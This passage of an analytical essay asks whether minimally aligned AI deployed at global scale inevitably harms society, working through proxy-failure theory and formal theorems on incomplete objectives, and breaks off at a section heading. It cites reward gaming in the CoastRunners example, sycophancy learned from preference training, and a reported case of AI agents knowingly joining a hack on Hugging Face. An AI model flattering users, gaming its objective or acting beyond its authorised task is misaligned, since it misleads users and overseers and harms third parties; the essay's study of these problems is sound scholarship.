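# Whether minimally aligned AI systems deployed at global scale inevitably cause societal harm

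## What minimal alignment is and what the claim says

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour fits a stated target. The target may be as narrow as the instructions a user types or as broad as a set of human values. A system is minimally aligned when it fits only part of its target. It follows instructions and avoids the gross harms its developers know about, but it is insensitive to other things people value. The large language models behind today's chatbots fit this description at least roughly, and hundreds of millions of people use them.

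Some argue that any minimally aligned AI system deployed at global scale must damage society, because whatever its objective leaves out will suffer. Others argue that harms from AI are hard to foresee, emerge gradually and depend on how people and institutions respond, so little about them follows from the objective alone. Deciding between these views is difficult while "aligned", "harm" and "inevitably" each have several meanings.

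### Aligned with what, and with whom

The word "minimal" has a precedent in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which separates the technical question of how to encode values in a machine from the normative question of which values to encode. On the normative question, Gabriel contrasts two conceptions of alignment. The minimalist conception ties AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes, while the maximalist conception aligns it with the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the whole world. Gabriel agrees with the minimalists that optimizing exclusively for almost any metric could turn out badly. But he thinks we may eventually have to go further, since a safe and reliable system could still be far from what people truly want.

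Read literally, the minimalist conception requires a system to avoid unsafe outcomes. If harm to society counts as unsafe, then a minimally aligned system cannot cause it, and the claim contradicts itself. The claim therefore needs a weaker notion of minimal alignment, such as the definition above, under which a system avoids the gross harms its developers know about but may still cause other harms.

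It also matters what a system is aligned to. Gabriel lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, and a system can match one of these but not another. His example is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximizing its score, and got a high score by circling endlessly without finishing the race. The score was a proxy objective, a measurable goal that a system pursues in place of what people want. Finishing the race was an unmentioned attribute, something people value that the proxy leaves out. Gabriel adds that even if a proxy is almost right, the outcome that maximizes it can be disastrous.

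Alignment also depends on whose goals the system is meant to pursue. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on other people. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarization. The type of alignment failure depends on what Mark wants, even though the model and the polarization are the same. If he finds out and does not change course, the failure is one of social alignment. If he is dismayed, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the model too narrow a goal.

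Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, which is harder to apply to a chatbot because its developer and its user are different people. Most technical work has concentrated on the simpler case of one person with one agent, as Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. They call for serious thought about social value alignment as well. The claim about societal harm is mainly about this neglected social side, because a system may serve each of its users and still fail everyone else.

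A side effect is a change, good or bad, that the system causes but that is not part of its objective. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither the user nor the developer. Korinek and Balwit add, as economists do, that these people have not agreed to it and that nobody compensates them. An effect can be both, or only one. A cleaning robot that breaks its owner's vase causes a side effect but not an externality, because the owner is the user. If a system is built to trick customers into buying things, the harm to them is an externality but not a side effect, since the trick is the system's objective.

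Societal harm is a loss to a large population or to shared institutions such as courts, schools and elections, rather than to one user. Not every large externality counts. Korinek and Balwit point out that if one company's AI system wins market share from a rival, the rival may lose heavily, yet prevailing norms permit the competition as long as consumers benefit and the company obeys the law. They also concede that society has no complete ranking of outcomes to align an AI system with. Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method short of dictatorship turns individual preferences into a full and rational social ordering. Society has only a partial ordering, made up of judgments that nearly everyone shares, such as that saving lives is good. Beyond those shared judgments, a dispute over whether an AI system has harmed society may really be about values, and measuring the system's effects will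 not settle it.

### How a language model comes to be partly aligned

Developers build up a language model's behaviour in steps rather than writing down its whole objective at once, and each step brings in some of what people value.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers have the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. People have written at length about fairness, privacy, grief and good manners, so a model that predicts such writing well contains a good deal of information about them, more than the word "minimal" suggests. But the objective at this stage rewards predicting an abusive forum post as much as predicting a considerate one. Better prediction would not solve this problem. Gabriel argues that inference from human-generated data cannot settle which values a system should have, because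 the data show what people do and believe, and people can be mistaken.

Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on sample requests paired with good answers. The model learns to treat text as a request and carry it out, which covers the first item on Gabriel's list and some of the second. This training misses whatever the sample writers had no occasion to show, including how an answer affects a neighbour, competitor or classmate, unless a writer happened to think of them.

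Preference training adjusts the model towards answers that human raters, users or a rating model prefer. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones raters will prefer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. A variant called direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without the second model. Preference training can teach qualities that people recognize more easily than they define, such as tact or a sensible length. It misses what a rater cannot see in the answer, including whether the advice worked, whether the user came to rely on the system too much, and what happened to third parties. Raters may also approve of inaccurate answers. Those who like agreement will reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter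 the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests.

Some developers supplement the raters with written principles. In Constitutional AI, a model uses a written list of principles to generate training feedback. Such a list can explicitly mention bystanders, privacy or democratic institutions, and so add to the training objective some, but not all, of what raters overlook. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, treats both raters' preferences and written principles as imperfect proxies, because the model has to generalize from a finite set of preferences, examples or principles to situations that training never contained.

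Safety filters run outside the model. They inspect prompts, answers and, where the model can act on a computer, its actions, and they block what looks dangerous. They are the most direct guard against known gross harms, but because each filter targets particular harms, they do little about a harm nobody designed a filter for. Großmann cites a proof that one can construct language models for which no efficient prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

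The resulting alignment is strongest on what users ask for, what raters notice, and what the people who wrote the principles and filters foresaw, and weakest on slow effects and on people absent from the conversation. In the claim, "omission" means that the training objective leaves an attribute out. The model may still have learned plenty about that attribute in pretraining, even if no later step rewards it, and how far that information shapes its behavior is an empirical question.

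### Where the claim comes from

The worry predates practical machine learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concludes that when two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose, and their communication about that purpose is incomplete, we must expect unsatisfactory results. His best-known sentence warns us to be sure that the purpose in the machine is "the purpose which we really desire". He applies this warning to machines so fast, and actions so irrevocable, that we lack the data to intervene before the action is complete, a condition that is easily lost in quotation. In such cases, being able to switch the machine off does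 not help an operator who learns too late that there was a reason to do it.

Russell (2014), a computer scientist, put this idea in mathematical terms in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, with an objective that depends on only *k* of them (*k* < *n*), will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If we care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. For example, suppose a program routes delivery vans to minimize total driving time and doesn't count noise in side streets. If a quiet street saves four seconds, the program sends every van down it, however much noise that creates. Optimization would not change a variable that had no bearing on driving time, so Russell's claim requires some link between the objective and the variables it leaves out. Later formal work has spelled out conditions under which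 the damage follows.

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) retells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flood. Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds two faults in the broom's instructions. First, the objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Second, it told the broom to maximize its *expected* score, so a broom that was 99.9% sure the cauldron was full, and had resources to spare, would keep fetching water to raise that probability slightly. An incomplete objective does much less damage in a system that stops when the job is done.

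*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned this worry into a research problem called "negative side effects". In its example, a robot must move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also contains walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list every possible disruption. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so an agent optimizing it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. Amodei and colleagues also argue that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because the world already reflects human preferences to some extent and a random change is more likely to make it much worse than much better.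 They add that designers want to avoid negative externalities, not side effects that everyone likes.

All of this is weaker than the claim. Wiener's warning applies only if we cannot intervene in time. Russell wrote "often" and "may". Amodei and colleagues wrote about averages, offered designers several remedies to try, and said they expected AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial. They also thought that systems which merely give recommendations to people had relatively limited potential for harm. That description fits a chatbot answering questions better than it fits the language models that now run software and act online. The bottle factory, the broom and the robot are each one machine with one owner, so extending these examples to a whole society takes a further argument.

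### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument for inevitable harm runs as follows.

1. The system's objective omits some things that people value.
2. Pursuing that objective damages at least some of what it omits.
3. Wide deployment makes the damage societal.
4. Nothing offsets the damage or corrects it in time.

If all four premises are true of a system, it follows that society ends up worse off for having it. But to show that this harm is inevitable, the premises must be ones that could not have been false, so evidence that each is usually true is not enough. If each premise held 90% of the time, given the ones before it, all four would hold and harm would follow about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is alarming but far from inevitable.

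The premises also differ in kind. The first concerns what developers wrote down or trained for, and it is hard to see how it could be false of any actual system. The second depends on how the things the system's objective counts are linked to the things it leaves out, and on how strongly the system optimizes. The third concerns whether small losses add up across society, since they may instead cancel out or fall on people who can easily bear them. The fourth concerns how quickly users, competitors, courts, regulators and developers learn, and has little to do with AI itself.

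Defenders of the opposing view can accept that AI systems do harm. They hold that the harm arises from the interaction of a system with people and institutions, so nobody can infer it from the system's objective. They also hold that it tends to emerge gradually and that its final size depends on how people respond. Großmann, who holds one version of this view, expects the important risks to appear as downstream effects that are hard to foresee, through competition, feedback and the responses of institutions. He also discusses the more reassuring position of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology" whose effects remain mediated by people and institutions. Großmann agrees that people and institutions mediate these effects but is less reassured, because institutions can create new risks as they adapt to new capabilities and incentives.

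This view most obviously challenges premise 4, but it also calls into question whether minimal alignment explains the harm. Großmann holds that even well-aligned systems can harm society, partly because alignment does not carry over from single systems to groups of them. If he is right, a society may suffer the same harm whether its AI systems are minimally or thoroughly aligned.

The opposing view also has weaknesses. A harm can be unavoidable even if it is hard to foresee in detail, just as an insurer knows there will be accidents next year without knowing which ones. Harm that emerges gradually gives people time to respond, but it can also go unnoticed for too long, as it did for Wiener's factory owner, who discovered the problem only when his warehouse was full.

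### Three readings of "inevitably" and two of "harm"

On the strictest reading, "inevitably" means that harm is certain in every case, so a single minimally aligned system that was used worldwide and did not harm society would refute the claim. On a second reading, it means that harm is overwhelmingly probable. This reading allows exceptions, but its defenders must say which systems the probability covers (all AI systems, all chatbots, or all systems with more than some number of users) and provide a track record or a model of how such systems cause harm.

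The third reading treats harm as the default, meaning what happens unless someone intervenes. Harm can be the default in this sense even if it is usually prevented. Premise 4 becomes a condition that needs no proof, and the claim is that harm follows if nobody offsets or corrects it. Wiener's warning fits this reading, as does the work on side effects, which aimed to find interventions. The weakness of the reading is that "intervene" is vague. If it covers every user who double-checks an answer and every customer who moves to a competitor, the claim describes a world without ordinary human behaviour and has little bearing on ours. If it covers only deliberate measures beyond what people and firms would do anyway, such as a new law or a redesign of the training objective, the claim is substantial and may be false.

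"Harm" also has two meanings. Gross harm means that some harm occurs, regardless of any benefits. Net harm means that the harms outweigh the benefits, compared with what would have happened without the system. With hundreds of millions of users, gross harm is close to certain for any technology, even kitchen knives, so predicting it requires no theory of alignment. Scale alone does not make net harm close to certain. Korinek and Balwit note that externalities can be positive, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits society far more than its developer, and that social alignment aims to weigh externalities properly, not necessarily to eliminate them. On their account, a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having.

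Judging net harm therefore requires a rule for combining people's gains and losses, and reasonable rules can give different answers from the same facts. Suppose ten people each start with a welfare of 10, and an AI system raises nine of them to 12 and lowers the tenth to 5. A utilitarian, who sums welfare with equal weights, finds a net benefit because the total rises from 100 to 113. A follower of John Rawls's maximin rule, who looks only at the worst-off person, finds a net harm because the lowest welfare falls from 10 to 5.

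The claim has six versions, because "inevitably" can be read in three ways and "harm" in two. The weakest version, that some harm occurs unless someone intervenes, is hardly worth disputing. The strongest is that every such system leaves society worse off on balance. This is the most natural reading of the claim as worded, but evidence for the weaker versions does not establish it. For example, a list of a thousand incidents shows gross harm, while showing net harm also requires accounting for the benefits and comparing the result with a world without the system.

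### How the claim can become true by definition

*Misalignment* can mean a departure from a target that someone fixed beforehand, or it can mean that the results were bad. The second meaning makes the strongest version of the claim true by definition, and therefore uninformative. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one such conception, on which a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the contexts where people use it, create, perpetuate or exacerbate undesirable societal trends. Under this definition, the claim that misaligned systems harm society means only that systems that worsen society worsen society. No observation could count against it, because any system that caused harm would be classed as misaligned, and if no harm appeared, we would conclude that the system was better aligned than we had thought.

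Under the first of his three claims, Großmann argues that harmful outcomes alone cannot establish misalignment, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and a misaligned one may cause none. The danger of inferring misalignment from harm is greater when the alignment target is vague. Intentions, for example, are unobservable, and after a disaster almost any consequence can be called "unintended". He asks us to suppose that an AI system had invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its conduct might well have counted as aligned given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society, the system would count as misaligned decades later under a test based on consequences. The law of negligence avoids this by judging an act on what people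 could have known at the time, and Großmann wants the same standard for alignment.

Misalignment can be defined without reference to harm. Großmann points to recent operational definitions that classify unauthorized or deceptive behaviour as misaligned whether or not it causes damage. His example is an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026. Some of the agents recognized that the attack was outside what their task intended and took part anyway, which can be established without calculating the losses.

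The outcome-based definition is still legitimate. It draws attention to careless deployment and developers' blind spots, which a narrow test of the model would miss. But it cannot be used in an argument that concludes that bad outcomes follow.

Premise 1 has the same problem, though less obviously. It can never fail if the only evidence that an objective omitted something valuable is that the thing was later harmed. Specifying what people value in advance is an imperfect remedy, because nobody can list everything, and Großmann adds that the list changes over time, partly because AI systems themselves influence what people want. But the argument doesn't need a complete list. It only needs to show that people valued some particular thing before the system arrived, using laws, surveys or their own conduct as evidence, and that the objective did not include it. Mark's recommendation model would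 meet this standard if its objective counted only engagement and there were evidence from before its launch that people cared about living in a less divided country. Meeting the standard would still leave open whether polarization then rose and whether the model caused it.

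## How pursuing an incomplete objective damages what it leaves out

An objective can omit something without harming it, so premise 2 needs a mechanism that explains why pursuing what the objective includes would use up or spoil what it omits.

### Proxy failure in general

In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, offered a reward for dead rats. As the corpses piled up, the officials switched to paying 1 cent for each tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats soon appeared in the city, perhaps because the catchers had let them live to breed. Some people also began to farm rats. When the programme ended, the farmers released their now worthless animals and the rat population surged.

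John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) call this proxy failure in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. A regulator (here, the officials) has a goal and rewards a measurable proxy for it, and the two then diverge, though not always completely. John and colleagues argue that proxies are almost unavoidable because a regulator cannot observe most goals directly or foresee every circumstance, and it needs a single scale on which to rank its options.

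John and colleagues argue that pressure towards failure arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal. This can happen without anyone cheating, since a training algorithm that keeps whatever scores well will sooner or later find such ways too. But they add that pressure does not guarantee failure. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal causally that it is hard to raise one without the other. Pressure on the regulator also helps prevent failure, since a firm that could go bankrupt has a reason to replace a misleading measure.

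In a published reply, Fernández-Dols (2024) argues that proxies should not be classed as failures or successes, because most of them are attempts to translate vague goals into precise measures, which is impossible. The objection is fair for a goal like "good education". It is weaker for the Hanoi bounty, because the number of rats in a city is a matter of fact, and it does not affect an argument that names a specific thing people valued beforehand.

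The bounty failed because people could produce tails without reducing the number of rats. But an objective can also do damage even when everything it counts is valuable, because pursuing it takes time, money or attention away from other things. The best-known formal version of premise 2 is based on this diversion of resources.

### A model with a limited budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a human who can change the world only through a powerful robot. The human represents any designer, and the robot represents any AI system.

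- The state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute the human values.
- The human's utility, *U*(*s*), rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the cost *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute *k* has a lower bound *b*ₖ as well.
- The robot's objective is a proxy that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*, and rises with each of them. The rest are unmentioned attributes.
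- The robot starts from some initial state and changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. It continues until the proxy is as high as the constraints permit, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this complete optimization.

The robot has no information about *U* beyond the proxy, but it is neither hostile nor mistaken. The model does not specify the route it takes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) examines a separate problem, in which objectives include every attribute but weigh some of them slightly wrongly.

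The model includes only one human, whereas the claim is about society. But the attributes can stand for the well-being of different people, as the philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). An unmentioned attribute then represents a person whom the objective does not count, and any effect on that person is an externality. This reading requires *U* to already include a way to trade one person's welfare against another's, which society can only partly agree on.

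### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

By Theorem 1, if the robot's path converges to some final state *e*, every attribute *k* that the proxy leaves out ends at its lower bound (*e*ₖ = *b*ₖ).

To prove this, suppose the robot had finished while some unmentioned attribute was still above its lower bound. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, since the loss would not affect it, so the robot could not have finished.

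Russell's delivery vans fit this pattern because the routing program can make deliveries faster by making the side streets noisier. Russell assumed that the variables in the objective were linked to those left out, and the shared budget is what links them.

Theorem 1 concerns individual attributes and does not show that the human is worse off overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may be optimal. A town that replaces its only car park with a hospital, for example, reduces parking to its minimum but may be much better off.

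The proof also assumes that every attribute draws on the same budget. Suppose instead that users leave a social network when its community becomes hostile, which reduces advertising revenue. A system that maximizes that revenue then has to keep the community tolerable, even if its objective leaves the community out. Theorem 1 does not cover an attribute that uses none of the budget, or one that helps produce something the objective includes.

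### A feed that improves before it gets worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four numbers to add up to at most 100. Because revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers build a proxy from revenue and engagement quality alone.

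Suppose each attribute has a lower bound of 0 and the feed starts in chronological order, with little revenue or engagement quality but plenty of diversity and well-being (1, 1, 6, 6). The squares add up to 1 + 1 + 36 + 36 = 74, which leaves 26 to spare. Suppose also that the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, that the system raises these two equally, and that it cuts diversity and well-being only when it must, and by equal amounts.

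| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| No budget to spare | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the peak | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system uses only spare capacity, so the proxy rises and nothing else falls. Once the budget is tight, each gain in the proxy reduces diversity and well-being. Utility still rises until the feed reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where it peaks at 20. After that, raising the proxy lowers utility, and the loss per unit of gain grows. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86.

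Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain such turning points with what they call sensitivity, roughly the utility the human gains from spending one more unit of the budget on an attribute. Formally, it is the rate at which utility rises with the attribute divided by the rate at which cost rises with it, or 1/(2*s*ₖ) in this example. At the start, a unit of budget is worth 1/2 when spent on revenue and 1/12 when spent on diversity, so shifting resources to revenue makes sense. At the peak, every attribute has a sensitivity of 1/10. At (7, 7, 1, 1), diversity is worth seven times as much as revenue per unit of budget, but the system keeps cutting it because the proxy has not changed.

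Up to the peak, anyone checking the feed would see the proxy and utility rising together, and might reasonably conclude that the proxy was a good one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a correlation between a measure and a target does not establish that maximizing the measure will maximize the target. Comparing only the start with the end would also mislead, because it would show utility rising slightly, from 14 to 14.14, and miss the drop of about 5.9 in between.

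The starting point matters just as much. A feed that begins at (5, 5, 5, 5) with the same objective and budget ends in the same place, but loses about 5.9 with no gains along the way. All these numbers are invented, and only experiments on real feeds could show where an actual platform lies on such a curve.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 is about overall utility and depends on a compactness condition. For every utility level *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. The condition does not include the lower bounds, which come in separately.

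Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is equivalent to the following condition. For any utility level *u*, however low, any proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that if *b*ₖ, the lowest value attribute *k* can take, is less than *B*, complete optimization of the proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower. Under compactness, then, optimizing an incomplete proxy can reduce utility to any level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

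To see why compactness leads to this result, consider all the feasible states with utility of at least *u*. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state the robot can still raise the proxy by taking a little from attribute *k*, provided the lower bound leaves room. The new state scores higher than every feasible state with utility of at least *u*, so its own utility must be below *u*. A robot that optimizes completely will eventually exceed the old score, and utility will then be below *u*. (If the proxy fluctuates on its way up, utility may recover at times, but it will keep dropping below *u*.)

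Conversely, if compactness fails, there is some endless path along which utility does not stay below a certain level, and a proxy can be designed to keep rising along that path. In a simple case from Neth, the cost limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy counts only *y*. With lower bounds of 0, the robot ends at *x* = 0 and *y* = 5. Utility is then 10, the highest possible, even though *x* is at its minimum, because each unit of *x* given up made room for a unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much. If the proxy counted only *x*, the robot would end at *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, with a utility of only 5. Even with the same values and resources, then, the harm can depend on which variable the proxy omits.

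Compactness is more likely to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns or takes more resources to increase as there is more of it. Many ordinary goods are like this, including sleep, money and company. The recommendation example does not quite fit the theorem, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as an instance. Squaring a negative number gives a positive one, so pushing diversity below 0 would use up budget instead of freeing it, and the system would gain nothing by doing so. Lower bounds below 0 would therefore leave the outcome at 14.14, so the example shows a rise and a fall but not an unlimited loss.

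### Two objections to the theorem

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation of proxy failure. He has two reasons, which he illustrates with a smaller example. Suppose we care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and utility is their sum. Resources limit us to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can go below 0. Utility is highest when both are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only happiness. Completely optimizing the proxy reduces beauty to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, where 2ˣ = 19.

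Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if we start at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if we start at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it alone does not determine whether optimization will leave us worse off. We gain from (2, 2) only because beauty cannot fall below 0. If its lower bound were −1, utility would end at about 3.29, which is lower than at either starting point. If the bound were −10, utility would end at about −5.68. Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if some lower bound is low enough, and it provides no evidence that actual lower bounds are.

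Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function that is bounded below, meaning one with a limit on how bad an outcome can be. If every state has a utility of at least some level *u*, the set in the definition contains every state the cost limit allows. That set is not compact, because attributes can fall indefinitely without exceeding the cost limit. Yet it is reasonable to think there is a worst possible outcome, and unbounded utility functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

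Proxy failure still occurs when utility is bounded. Neth replaces *x* + *y* in the example with 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x* + *y*)), which ranks every state in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Maximizing happiness from (3, 3) still lowers utility, from about 0.998 to about 0.986. The drop looks small only because the new function compresses the scale.

Both objections succeed, but only against a particular use of the theorem. Compactness determines when losses can become arbitrarily large. A society can be worse off without its losses being arbitrarily large, so showing ordinary harm requires a different condition.

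### Balance in place of compactness

Neth proposes two conditions. The weaker, Minimal Balance, is that in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one attribute the proxy leaves out is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, complete optimization leaves all of these attributes at their lower bounds, so under this condition the robot cannot end in a state that maximizes true utility.

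He argues informally for Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed pool of resources. True utility is like a fair settlement among all of them, while the proxy is like a settlement reached without some of them. It would be surprising if the fair settlement gave nothing to the parties the proxy leaves out.

Optimization can fall short of the best achievable world without causing harm. In the happiness and beauty example, Minimal Balance holds for the start at (2, 2), and optimization still improves matters. Neth therefore adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance, which compares outcomes with the start. It requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound at the start, and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than the start. In symbols, writing *s*(0) for the start, there is an unmentioned *k*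 with *s*ₖ(0) > *b*ₖ, and *U*(*s*(0)) > *U*(*s*) for every feasible *s* in which *s*ₖ = *b*ₖ.

By Theorem 1, complete optimization takes *k* to its lower bound. Under Actual Balance, every feasible state with *k* at its lower bound is worse than the start, so complete optimization ends in a loss. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6 and no feasible state without beauty exceeds 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). The condition allows some worthwhile trade-offs as *k* falls, and it also allows utility to fall from the first step.

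Actual Balance also suits a claim about society better than Compactness does, because it requires only an ordering of states from worse to better, while Compactness requires a utility scale on which the sizes of gains and losses are meaningful. Neth notes that the ordering need not be complete. People who cannot agree on a general formula for welfare may still agree that a country with no privacy at all would be worse than the one they live in, and that agreement is enough for Actual Balance.

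The condition is slightly stronger than the conclusion requires. Suppose the recommendation feed starts at (4, 4, 4, 4), with a utility of 16. Complete optimization lowers utility to 14.14. But Actual Balance fails, because a feed with no diversity, or one with no well-being, could still reach about 17.3 by dividing its budget equally among the other three attributes. It would be enough to show that the start is better than every feasible state in which *all* the unmentioned attributes are at their minimum.

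A more serious worry is that Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. Theorem 1 identifies the state that optimization leads to, and Actual Balance adds that this state is worse than the present one. Neth supports it by appealing to the idea that the present world, though far from optimal, is at least somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. That is plausible for a functioning school system or a healthy press, but much less so where what the objective counts is desperately scarce, as at (2, 2). I think Neth has rightly turned a mathematical question into an empirical one about the starting point.

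He also defines two measures of the loss from maximizing a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. For the start at (2, 2), the ideal loss is about 2.4 and the actual loss is about −0.25, which is a gain. Critics and defenders of a technology can therefore both be right if the critics compare it with what it could have been and the defenders compare it with what came before. Actual proxy loss is closer to net harm, but it equals net harm only if the world would not have changed without the system.

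### What a deployed chatbot has in common with the robot

The robot pursues a fixed objective, draws on scarce shared resources and optimizes completely. A deployed chatbot meets these assumptions to very different degrees.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that developers typically train a model, stop early and release it with frozen parameters. Such a model is not explicitly optimizing an objective about outcomes while in use, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Developers can change the objective before they train the next version. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can typically patch an objective to rule out any particular failure once somebody has identified it, but that the possible failures are too numerous to list in advance.

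The model can still apply, because its robot can represent the company instead of the chatbot. A company that releases one version after another and keeps whatever increases usage is also raising a proxy score. Even if it rewrites the training objective each time, its commercial objective may stay the same. In that case, each release continues along the curve in the recommendation example from where the last one stopped. Whether a given company behaves this way depends on its management rather than its algorithms.

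Only some goals compete for limited resources. A user's time is limited, so a reader who gets two paragraphs of reassurance may not read a third containing the caveats. But correct spelling does not reduce privacy, and users often prefer the accurate answer. Accuracy and approval conflict mainly where the truth is unwelcome. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) says that in those cases, optimizing for preference ratings can make answers less truthful.

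*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) provides experimental evidence of such a trade. When researchers trained five language models to sound warmer, the models made more factual errors and affirmed more false beliefs. Training for one valued quality damaged another, but it did not drive accuracy to a minimum, and the result does not establish that warmth and accuracy must compete. People can be both kind and correct, and the training may have moved the models to a worse state when an equally warm and more accurate one was available.

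Of Theorem 1's assumptions, complete optimization is the one that chatbots meet least well. Developers stop training early, and they often also penalize a language model during preference training for drifting too far from its pretrained version. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that a trained system does not fully satisfy its learning objective. This partly protects against the harm in Theorem 1, whose conclusion applies only at the end of the optimization process, but a system that misses the maximum of its proxy may also deviate in ways that nobody wanted.

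The robot also controls the state of the world, while a chatbot mostly produces text that people then use, ignore or argue with. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent proxy failure, but thinks it would be unwise to trust that outside influences will always work in our favour. He is particularly concerned about AI because training involves intense optimization and one system could be deployed across the whole planet. Neither reason implies how soon losses would appear. His conditions, like Theorems 1 and 2, concern the long run and don't specify how fast utility falls.

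### Whether premise 2 holds always, usually or conditionally

Premise 2 does not always hold. In the recommendation example, the system more than tripled its proxy score before it reduced diversity or well-being, so a system that stops in time may damage nothing that its objective omits. An attribute that does not compete with anything in the objective can remain undamaged even under complete optimization. To say that the premise usually holds, we would have to know how often omitted attributes compete in practice with those the objective includes, and we cannot learn that from a theorem.

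Pursuing an incomplete objective necessarily damages an omitted attribute when that attribute competes with something the objective counts, no spare resources remain, and optimization continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can improve if the robot leaves unmentioned attributes alone or the human keeps revising the objective, so their work does not predict that every incomplete objective will cause damage.

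A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can easily meet these conditions for something people value. Its objective omits thousands of such things, and at least one of them probably competes with user approval. But if premise 2 means only this, it gives the rest of the argument very little support. Showing that people end up worse off overall also requires showing that what they lose, given how low it actually falls, matters more than what they gain. Whether it does may well depend on whether their town has good doctors and teachers.

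## How accurate an objective must be, and how hard it is pursued

Developers could keep testing a system and correcting its incomplete objective until the objective matches people's judgments about almost everything. Whether the remaining errors matter depends on where they lie and on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the system or its training searches for outcomes that score high on the objective.

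### When one mistake is enough

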